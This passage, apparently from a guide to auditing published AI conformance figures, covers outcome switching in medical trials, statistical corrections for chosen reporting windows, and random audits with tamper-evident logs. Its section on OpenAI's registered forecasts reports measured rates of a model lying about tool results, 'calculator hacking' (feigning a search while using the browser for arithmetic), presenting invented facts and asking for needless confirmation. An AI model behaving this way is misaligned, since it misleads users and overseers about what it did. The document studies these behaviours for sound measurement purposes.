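But many other things changed around 2000. The share of trials that used placebos hardly moved, from 60% to 64%, so a shift towards comparing new treatments with effective drugs is unlikely to explain the drop in successes. Industry funding is also an unlikely cause, because companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and their support would be expected to favour positive results. More of the earlier trials measured intermediate outcomes such as blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, on which a benefit may be easier to show. However, a count from Kaplan and Irvin's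 tables shows a similar drop among trials that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks, from 7 successes in 14 trials to 1 in 21.

Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Very large trials often fail to favour the treatment anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 favoured it on the main outcome.

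Registration seems likely to have contributed to the drop, but Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that it was the cause, and their data cannot show how much it contributed. A developer's conformance figure may similarly fall when its first sampling plan takes effect. If it does, the assistant may be no worse than before, and the earlier figures may have been too high.

### Checking articles against their plans

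Registration does little good if nobody compares the results with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial report that five leading medical journals published in a six-week period in late 2015 against the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began.

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with undeclared departures from the plan | 58 of 67 (87%) |
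| Planned main outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| Outcomes added without a declaration | 365, or 5.4 per trial |

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT lets researchers change an outcome if the article declares and explains the change, so Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct. The 87% therefore measures undisclosed changes, not how many articles reached the wrong conclusion. An earlier review found that switching outcomes had favoured significant results in half of the trials where researchers could check.

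The count also depends on whether each time point is treated as a separate outcome. One trial measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and the project counted 21 added outcomes because the plan had not named the time points. The trial's researchers objected that this exaggerated the problem. Their objection is understandable, but there is a good reason for the stricter count, since the CLASS article on celecoxib had misled readers largely through its choice of time point.

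The journals published 23 of the 58 correction letters that Goldacre and colleagues sent, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal* said it had no space for every planned secondary outcome, although articles in the sample each reported several unplanned ones. It also said that any interested reader could compare an article with its plan, which took the project's researchers between one and seven hours per trial.

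Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that researchers should be able to change a bad plan, but the guidelines already allow this. According to the COMPare project's website, the *Annals* later began to require protocols with dated amendments and said it planned to publish them alongside the articles. The journal told reporters it had planned this before the criticism. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction to one article.

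In a companion article, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 research teams. Some defended their articles by pointing to protocols that outsiders could not read. One team running a blood pressure trial had registered different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither set matched its protocol from June. A researcher with several plans on file can pick the one that best fits the results.

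A developer should keep one sampling plan in one public place. The developer could also make checking much quicker by listing each clause of the plan in every report, noting what it did and any departures.

### OpenAI's registered forecasts

OpenAI has registered predictions about how a model would behave in real use and then published what happened. In March 2026, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 unwanted behaviours in GPT-5.4 Thinking, ranging from harassment to lying about a tool's results. They specified the behaviours, the formula for scoring the forecasts and a measurement window of 7 to 21 days after release.

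The forecasts came from the replay method described earlier, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. The researchers cut off each conversation with the previous model, GPT-5.2, after a randomly drawn user message and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders with fixed instructions then checked the replies for each behaviour, and the share that showed it was the forecast. After release, the same graders checked real replies from about 700,000 conversations. Both samples left out the traffic described earlier, such as Temporary Chats, business products and the Codex coding agent.

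The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
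| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. This is accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something.

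Most of the large errors seem to come from differences between the replay system and the real product. Williams and colleagues tested this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where the mix of prompts could not have caused the errors. They estimate that a perfectly realistic replay would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, a difference in how the two systems generated replies.

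The forecasts also tended to be too optimistic. Of the 20, 12 were too low and 7 too high. OpenAI had published even earlier estimates at launch, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). For example, it estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, and the measured figure was 99.9366%. That is a difference of less than 0.02 percentage points, but it means the violation rate was 36% higher than estimated. Measured violation rates were higher than the launch estimates in 10 of the 11 areas of disallowed content. Added together, they came to about 310 per 100,000 instead of 180.

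This comparison is loose because the measurements may have changed. For sexual content, the system card reports a violation rate of 60 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, while the research paper reports 89 for the same model. Unless the grader and sample are fixed, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between a forecast and an outcome comes from the model.

### Which results OpenAI had registered

The research paper describes the first registration, dated March 6, as coming before the model's release. But the system card is dated March 5, and a LessWrong post, *the current sota model was released without safety evals*, gives that day as the release date. The discrepancy matters little here because the measurement window opened a week after release.

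A more important change came later, on April 20, when the researchers replaced their forecasts with new ones from a more realistic replay system. The measurement window had closed by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the comparison data.

Two of the registered hypotheses compared the method with simpler forecasts. One forecast assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2, and the other used tests on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The paper gives p-values for all three versions of the analysis.

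| Version | Better than assuming no change? | Better than difficult prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The method did not significantly beat the assumption of no change in any version. Its advantage over difficult prompts was not significant in the original forecasts, and Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One of the errors, a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2, had favoured their method. If they had published only the last row, readers could have mistaken 0.047 for the result of a successful advance test.

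The paper's most striking result, 92% accuracy on the direction of large changes against 54% for the difficult prompts, was not a registered hypothesis. It also pools GPT-5.4 with two earlier releases that the researchers studied retrospectively. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the scores were 74% and 59%. Counting only large changes therefore more than doubles the method's lead, although it is reasonable to care most about them because they matter most to a release decision.

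The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about one reply in 35,000. The audit of real conversations found none. This result depends on the assumption that the audit detects any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Rarer behaviours could also fall below the threshold. A behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages, the limit OpenAI gives for its method, would be expected only three or four times in 700,000 replies.

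### Outdated, vague and private plans

Products change quickly, so a plan published in January may not fit the assistant that people use in June. The developer can publish a dated amendment that gives the reason for the change and says what results its staff had seen before making it. For perhaps 12 weeks, it should report the figure under both the old and the new definitions.

Suppose the developer in the running example moves agent tasks into a separate report, and in the same week conformance in short chats falls from 99.5% to 99.3%.

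| Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old, with agent tasks | 98.75% | 98.57% |
| New, without agent tasks | 99.13% | 98.95% |

If the developer published only the figure under the definition in force at the time, it would rise from 98.75% to 98.95%, even though both definitions show a fall of 0.18 points. Here the second figure requires no extra grading as long as the developer still grades agent tasks for their own report. If the grader changes instead, the developer can have both versions grade the same conversations during the overlap. If the old definition can no longer be applied, for example because a product has closed, the developer should end the old series and say why.

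Vagueness is harder to fix, because a vague plan can look complete. A promise to grade "a representative sample of recent conversations" might let the developer choose among four weeks, three sets of products and two graders, which makes 24 possible figures. If these were independent, each based on 1,000 graded conversations with a true rate of 97%, the highest would be about one percentage point too high on average. In practice the figures would overlap, which reduces the inflation from chance, but real differences between products or graders could increase the total inflation. One way to test a plan is to give it to two teams with access to the same logs. If they would calculate the figure differently, the plan leaves at least one choice unspecified.

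A private plan gives the public none of this protection, because the developer can rewrite it without anyone knowing. A legal duty to have a plan does not necessarily solve the problem. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a plan for monitoring them after they reach the market. The plan is part of the system's technical documentation, which providers keep for regulators and need not publish. It could help a regulator hold a company to its commitments, but readers of a published conformance figure could not check the plan.

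A developer may have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as grading instructions that would help people evade its safeguards. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of those details in advance and reveal the text later. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. But a developer could file fingerprints of ten plans and reveal only the one that gave the best figure, so it should register a single plan and keep a public list of everything it files.

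A developer can still break a precise public plan, and only outside checks will reveal some breaches. But if the developer promises reports for four weeks in April and never publishes them, readers will know that four figures exist or should exist, and they can ask for them.

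## Statistics that allow for the choice of window

A sampling plan can fix every window in advance, but a developer may prefer to monitor its figures and decide later which to report. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that choice. Statisticians can widen the interval by the right amount if they know which choices the developer could have made.

### Repeated looks at a growing total

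Medical researchers often check a trial's results before it ends. Suppose two treatments work equally well and the researchers test for a difference at the 5% level each time they look. If they look once, they get a false alarm 5% of the time, but if they look five times as the data accumulate, they get at least one about 14% of the time. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this effect in 1969. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the false-alarm rates and the stricter significance levels that correct them.

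| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 100 looks at a running total, the chance of a false alarm is 37%, and anyone who keeps looking will eventually get one. The chance would rise faster if each look used fresh data, because a running total changes only partly between looks. Five separate samples would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

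In one of Pocock's examples, a lymphoma trial, the difference between two drug combinations passed the 5% test at the fifth look but missed the 1.58% level, so he calls it interesting but inconclusive. To use these levels, researchers must decide beforehand how often they will look. McPherson had made the same point in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

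An uncorrected result can influence decisions for years. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) describes four trials of cooling patients after cardiac arrest. Together the trials suggested a 17% reduction in deaths, with a 95% interval for the risk ratio from 0.70 to 1.00, and for ten years guidelines recommended cooling. Correcting for repeated testing and the small number of patients widened the interval to between 0.63 and 1.12. A later trial made a reduction of that size unlikely.

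If a developer tests its running total against last year's 97% every week for 12 weeks, it has roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing a significant difference in at least one week, even if the assistant never changes. About half of those differences will look like improvements.

### A fixed list of windows

When the list of windows is known, the simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among them. The chance that at least one of *k* intervals misses its true value is at most the sum of their separate chances, so if each interval may miss with probability 0.05/*k*, the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%.

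In the running example, the assistant conforms in 97% of conversations and the developer grades 1,000 a week for 12 weeks. With ordinary 95% intervals, the chance that at least one of the 12 misses the true rate is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The correction allows each interval only a 0.05/12, or 0.42%, chance of missing, so the developer must add and subtract 2.87 standard errors instead of 1.96. For a best week of 97.9%, this widens the interval from 97.0% to 98.8% to one from 96.6% to 99.2%. An exact binomial calculation, which is safer when that week contains only 21 violations, gives 96.2% to 99.0%.

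The Bonferroni correction grows slowly with the number of windows. The margin is 3.30 standard errors for 52 weekly windows and 3.41 for the 78 overlapping seven-day windows in 12 weeks. For overlapping windows, the margin is wider than necessary because their errors tend to occur together. For example, Pocock's table allows a significance level of 1.06% at each of ten looks at a running total, whereas Bonferroni would allow only 0.5%.

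The correction widens the interval but does not change the estimate. If a developer publishes 97.9% with a corrected interval, the figure is still 0.88 points too high on average, so a headline that omits the interval is as misleading as it would be without the correction.

### An interval that holds at every stopping point

The Bonferroni correction requires a list of possible windows, but a developer who doesn't know how long it will continue grading can use a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of intervals, one after each graded case, and the probability that all of them cover the true value is at least 95%. An ordinary interval has a 95% chance of covering the true value at any one sample size chosen in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the difference is whether "for all *t*" is inside the probability statement, where *t* is the number of graded cases.

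A gambling game shows how this is possible. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the assistant's violation rate is 3%. Each conforming conversation multiplies the money by 98/97, and each violation multiplies it by 2/3. If the rate really is 3%, the game is fair:

0.97 × 98/97 + 0.03 × 2/3 = 1

In a fair game without borrowing, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. This is Ville's inequality. The game here is fair if the true violation rate is 3%, but it favours the gambler if the rate is 2%. A thousand conversations with 20 violations turn $1 into about $7, and 2,000 with 40 violations turn it into about $49. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence against a 3% rate.

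A statistician can run such a game against every possible rate at once and discard each rate whose gambler reaches $20. The remaining rates form the interval. The game against the true rate is fair, so the chance of ever discarding the true rate is at most 5%.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit 95% bound for outcomes between 0 and 1. Count a conforming case as 1 and a violation as 0. After *t* graded cases, the interval extends on each side of the conformance figure by

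[ 1.7 × √( V × (ln ln 2V + 3.8) ) + 3.4 × ln ln 2V + 13 ] / t

Here V is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome and the average of the outcomes before it, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. For the assistant, V is about 0.0291 × t.

This formula works for any sample size, but Howard and colleagues recommend it only where a simple formula is essential, because bounds computed numerically can be tighter. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) gives a narrower but approximate interval that relies on large samples. The user can choose the sample size at which this interval is narrowest, which is 12,000 cases in the last column below.

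| Graded so far | Ordinary interval | Howard and colleagues' formula | Waudby-Smith and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 week) | ± 1.06 points | ± 3.87 points | ± 2.16 points |
| 4,000 (4 weeks) | ± 0.53 | ± 1.54 | ± 0.85 |
| 12,000 (12 weeks) | ± 0.31 | ± 0.79 | ± 0.47 |
| 52,000 (1 year) | ± 0.15 | ± 0.35 | ± 0.23 |

After 12 weeks, the narrower sequence is about one and a half times as wide as the ordinary interval. In return, the developer can stop at any time. It can even look back over the whole year and choose the end date with the best running total, and the interval for that date is still valid.

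### When the start is also free

A confidence sequence protects against a free choice of end date only if the start date is fixed. If a developer restarts its count after a bad week and presents the new start date as planned, the interval does not account for that choice.

If there are 12 possible starting weeks, the developer can run a confidence sequence from each and divide the 5% error rate equally among them, as in a Bonferroni correction, so that each gets 0.42%. For the full 12 weeks, this widens the narrower interval from ± 0.47 to ± 0.60 points.

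An endless series of possible starts needs unequal shares. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, allow the sequence with the *n*th start an error of

6α / (π² n²)

where α is the total error. With a total of 5%, the first start gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the twelfth 0.02%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, but sequences that start later must be wider. As a result, a monitor built this way usually takes longer to notice a change late in a product's life. If each sequence instead keeps the full 5%, the monitor reacts faster, but it may raise a false alarm as often as once every 20 steps on average.

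Some developers will fix the end date, such as yesterday, and choose how far back to count. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, address this case by running a confidence sequence backwards in time. In a later article, they caution that this typically works only for independent observations, which could be a problem when the same users return day after day.

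A developer who can choose both the start and the end of the window can correct for every possible window. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) uses a bound of this kind, which holds for all candidate windows at once. Twelve weeks contain 84 days and therefore 84 × 85 / 2 = 3,570 windows of whole days. The Bonferroni correction then requires about 4.34 standard errors, so each interval is 2.2 times as wide as an ordinary one. This is a modest increase given that it allows any window to be chosen, although very short windows contain too few violations for the normal approximation to hold.

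Even a fully corrected interval describes only the chosen window, so if the count starts after a repair, readers still cannot tell that the weeks before it were faulty.

### What the interval covers when behaviour drifts

The assistant's true rate may change while the developer is counting. The sequences of Howard and colleagues and of Waudby-Smith and colleagues remain valid if it does, but they cover the average rate since the start, which may differ from the current rate.

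If the true rate falls from 97% to 95% after eight weeks, the 12-week average is 96.33%, as in the earlier example, and the narrower sequence runs from about 95.8% to 96.9%. This interval correctly covers the average but excludes the current rate of 95%, so readers also need a figure for a recent window.

The same averaging can delay an alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor a model's average error since deployment. Their method raises an alarm when a lower bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. If violations rise from 3% to 5% after four weeks, and the tolerance is half a percentage point, the average passes 3.5% within two weeks of the rise. If they rise after 40 weeks, it takes 14 weeks. These figures leave out sampling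 error, which would add to the delay.

The method needs few human grades. A machine grades many cases, and people grade a small random sample to measure the machine's bias. If the machine finds violations in 2.0% of a large batch and 2.2% of the human-graded sample, but people find them in 3.0% of that sample, the corrected estimate is 2.0 + (3.0 − 2.2), or 2.8%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the machine's grades are, although poor grades make the monitor slower.

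Ordinary tests can fail badly under continuous monitoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common check on automated graders, which compares a grader's scores with human labels over a rolling window and runs a 5% test after every new observation. The check raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative uses the same betting argument as a confidence sequence. The current grader regularly rescores a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Because these items never change, any shift in their scores must come from the grader, while a fall in the scores of new outputs alone suggests a change in the product. In 60 runs with a real change of grader version, the method attributed the shift to the grader every time. When the grader was given stricter instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues reduce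 the problem by keeping to one version of the grading model when possible and checking every update against human-reviewed cases.

Other monitors check for changes in the traffic. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) estimates how likely a safety classifier is to be correct on each new case, without using human labels, and adds up the evidence that these estimates have fallen. Its experiment gradually mixed unfamiliar categories of harm into recorded traffic. A developer could use an alarm based on this evidence to decide which traffic humans should grade, but the alarm is not a conformance figure.

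Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitoring should treat conversations as a connected stream, because users adapt to earlier answers and models receive updates. After an alarm, guarantees may need to be rebuilt for the new conditions. That would be a legitimate reason to start a new series of conformance figures, as long as the old series stays public.

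### Reading a rolling series

A change in a rolling figure depends equally on the day that enters the window and the day that leaves it, as in the earlier four-week example. Readers can use this to learn about single days even if the developer publishes no daily results. If every day has the same number of graded conversations and the window is *L* days long, then

new day − dropped day = L × (today's figure − yesterday's figure)

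Suppose a 30-day figure rises from 96.5% on Monday to 97.0% on Tuesday. The half-point rise, which looks like an improvement, means only that the new day was 15 points (0.5 × 30) better than the day it replaced. No day can exceed 100%, so the dropped day was at 85% or below. If the figure also fell by half a point 30 days earlier, the bad day probably entered the window then.

In this example, the assistant had one day at 82% and every other day at 97%:

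(29 × 97 + 82) / 30 = 96.5%

On Tuesday it conformed 97% of the time, as usual. The whole rise came from the bad day leaving the window.

Rounding limits what a reader can infer this way. When a developer publishes figures to one decimal place, the difference between two of them can be wrong by 0.1 points, which becomes three points when multiplied by 30. The reader in the example can then conclude only that the dropped day was at 88% or below. The calculation is useless if the figures are rounded to whole percentages.

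The differences also do not reveal each day's result. To work that out, a reader needs the daily results for one complete window. Each new day's result then equals the dropped day's result plus *L* times the change in the rolling average. If daily volumes vary, for example because fewer people use the assistant at weekends, the reader also needs the number of graded cases for each day. It is much easier for the developer to publish the daily counts of graded cases and violations.

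### A format for reporting

A good report starts with that full series and adds a few summaries with fixed definitions. The table shows a year in which the developer graded 1,000 conversations a week. The assistant conformed in 97% of conversations in 51 of the weeks and in 90% in one faulty week, two months before the end of the year.

| Summary | Figure | 95% interval | Type of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
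| Latest week | 97.0% | 95.9% to 98.1% | Ordinary |
| Last 4 weeks | 97.0% | 96.5% to 97.5% | Ordinary |
| Last 12 weeks | 96.4% | 96.1% to 96.7% | Ordinary |
| Worst week | 90.0% | 86.9% to 93.1% | Bonferroni, 52 weeks |
| Worst 4 weeks in a row | 95.3% | 94.2% to 96.3% | Bonferroni, 49 windows |
| Whole year | 96.9% | 96.6% to 97.1% | Confidence sequence |

Ordinary intervals are adequate for the first three rows because the calendar sets those windows. The worst windows need a correction because the developer finds them by searching. Even with no fault, the worst of 52 weeks would average about 95.8% by chance, with a corrected interval from 93.7% to 97.9%. That interval includes 97%, so such a week would be no cause for concern. The interval around 90% is far below 97%, which shows that something went wrong.

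Publishing the worst window also makes it harder to hide a failure by choosing a convenient length. In this example, the latest week and the last four weeks both look perfect, and the annual figure is only 0.1 points below normal, but the worst week shows how badly the assistant can behave after a faulty update.

None of these methods corrects for a biased sample. A confidence sequence built only from short conversations would converge to their 98% conformance rate rather than the 97% rate for all traffic.

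## Random audits and who draws the sample

A developer can publish a sampling plan, use the right confidence interval and still report a false figure if it chooses which cases to count or changes their grades. The main protection is a random audit, in which an outside party draws cases or periods at random and the developer does not know the draw beforehand. The developer should not supply the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company can pick a sample that passes statistical tests of representativeness and still makes an unfair system look fair.

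An auditor can check a published figure more effectively by comparing grades conversation by conversation than by comparing averages. If the auditor draws and grades 300 of the assistant's conversations and the true rate is 97%, the standard error is almost one percentage point, so the auditor could not reliably tell 97% from 98%. But if the developer recorded a pass for a conversation that plainly breaks the rules, something is wrong with that record, even if the two averages agree.

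### How many records to check

Let *f* be the share of the developer's records that are wrong. As in the calculation for a sample without violations, *n* independent draws all miss the wrong records with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that the auditor finds at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of records are wrong, 300 checks will find at least one with a probability of 95%.

| Share of records that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
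|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 3% | 99 | 152 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The size of the log has little effect on the precision of a random audit. Checking 300 randomly chosen conversations gives about as precise an estimate for a log of 100 million as for a log of 100,000, so even a very large developer can afford this kind of audit.

A few wrong records can change a conformance figure. If the developer grades 1,000 conversations and finds 30 violations, it can raise its figure from 97% to 98% by recording ten of those violations, or 1% of its records, as passes. An auditor who rechecks 300 of the 1,000 has about a 97% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. This is slightly higher than the formula gives, because the auditor never draws the same record twice.

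The formula assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong record when it sees one. If it recognises only half of them, 300 checks have a 78% chance of success instead of 95%.

Honest disagreement between graders is a bigger difficulty. Suppose two careful graders would disagree about 2% of conversations. An auditor would find about six disagreements in 300 checks of an honest developer, and about nine if the developer had also falsified 1% of its records. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. The auditor would need about 2,600 checks to tell the two developers apart with 95% reliability.

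The auditor can reduce this problem by rerunning the developer's own grader, with the same version and instructions, and checking whether the grades match those recorded. It can also check which grader was more lenient in each disagreement. If the disagreements are honest, each grader should sometimes pass a response that the other fails, unless one is stricter, whereas a developer that wants a better figure will only turn failures into passes.

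### When misreporting stops paying

An audit can also prevent misreporting, provided that the developer expects to lose by it. Let *G* be the developer's gain from a false figure, *a* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit detects and proves the misreporting, and *L* the penalty. The developer pays the penalty with probability a × d, so its expected profit from misreporting is

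G − a × d × L

Honest reporting brings neither the gain nor the penalty. A developer that cares only about expected profit will therefore report honestly if

a × d × L > G

For example, if a false figure is worth $1 million, the chance of an audit is 10% and an audit detects it 95% of the time, the penalty must exceed about $10.5 million to deter it. The penalty could include lost customers as well as a fine.

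A fixed penalty may deter small lies but not large ones. In the example with 30 violations, hiding all 30 might be worth $3 million, three times as much as hiding ten. But the chance of detection can rise only from 95% to almost 100%, so the penalty would have to exceed $30 million to deter the larger lie. A $15 million fine would deter only the smaller one, which is a good reason to make penalties grow with the size of the misreporting.

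The more weeks a developer misreports, the more likely a random audit is to fall on one of them. If each week has an independent 10% chance of an audit, a developer that misreports every week for a year has a 99.6% chance of being audited at least once. If the old records still exist, the auditor can then check the other weeks too.

### Who pays the auditor

The auditor may also have a reason to misreport. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year, and each normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

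About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The others came under a system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
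- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings best earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also arranged unannounced repeat readings at some plants that had stayed in the old system, to measure its accuracy. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The old price was also well below the estimated cost of the required measurements, so some auditors had probably never taken them.

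The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

The plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below plants under the old system about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because plants just over a limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

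Because the experiment tested all four changes together, it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeat readings alone would give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest if it still relied on the plant to rehire it. In terms of the deterrence condition, the new system both reduced the auditor's gain from lying and raised the expected cost.

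The experiment covered one heavily industrial state for two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the people who repeat the readings began to collude with the auditors. Still, AI auditors who depend on developers for future work would have a similar conflict of interest. A regulator could assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second auditor regrade a fifth of their cases.

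### A certain audit with a weak penalty

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether the threat of an audit reduced corruption in village road projects in Indonesia. A government programme gave villages money to surface dirt roads, and corrupt officials could keep some of it by billing for more rock, sand or labour than they used. Some of the 608 villages, chosen at random, were told before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely audit them. The others had the usual chance of about 4%.

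Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten holes at random places in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. A village's missing spending was the difference between what it said it had spent and what the road should have cost.

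Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in those that expected one. The difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly missed the 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.058). Including small related works such as culverts, the drop was 9.1 points, which was significant (p = 0.034). In one version of the analysis, the drop for roads was only 4.8 points and could have been due to chance. Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight points.

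The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of this. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had an audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for one.

But almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain of an audit. In the deterrence condition, *a* was close to 1, but *d* and *L* were small. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or improper bidding, and could not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The auditors did read out their findings at a public meeting, which could lead a village head to lose the next election. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the head faced an election within two years.

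Some of the corruption may also have moved into hiring, which the auditors did not check. Officials in audited villages gave more project jobs to relatives. A developer whose auditors looked only at ordinary chats might similarly neglect agent tasks.

Olken also tested monitoring by the villagers themselves. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but missing spending fell much less than with audits, and the drop was not statistically significant. Villagers did reduce missing wages, which they had a personal reason to watch. Users of an AI system likewise complain mainly about problems that affect them personally.

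### Fixing the log before the draw

An engineer can dig up a road months after its construction, but a developer could edit a conversation seconds after learning that an auditor had drawn it. The developer therefore has to commit to its records before the draw, in the following order:

1. At the end of each day, the developer numbers every conversation and stores its text, its traffic segment and any grade.
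2. It publishes the number of records and a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete log.
3. A published program then selects records with the result of a later public lottery, as in the sampling plan, and the developer gives these records to the auditor.
4. The auditor checks the records against the fingerprint and regrades them, and it counts any record that the developer fails to produce as wrong.

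If the developer changes a record after step 2, the fingerprint no longer matches. The lottery number also protects the developer, because the auditor cannot pick out embarrassing cases and present them as typical.

The auditor does not need the whole log to check the fingerprint. The developer can calculate a fingerprint for each record, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and repeat until only one is left. In a log of 100,000 records, this takes 17 rounds. The auditor can then verify one conversation using its text and 17 other fingerprints, without seeing the remaining conversations. If a user asks the developer to delete a conversation, the developer can delete the text but keep the fingerprint, then report how many of the drawn records are missing for this reason.

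A fingerprint cannot show that the log was complete, because a developer could leave out bad conversations before publishing the fingerprint. To check, the auditor can use the assistant as an ordinary customer, keep copies of the conversations and later ask for proof that the log contains them. If the developer leaves out every violating conversation, and these make up 3% of traffic, 100 test conversations have about a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing from the log. This works only if the developer cannot recognise the auditor's accounts. The auditor could also compare the number of records with billing data.

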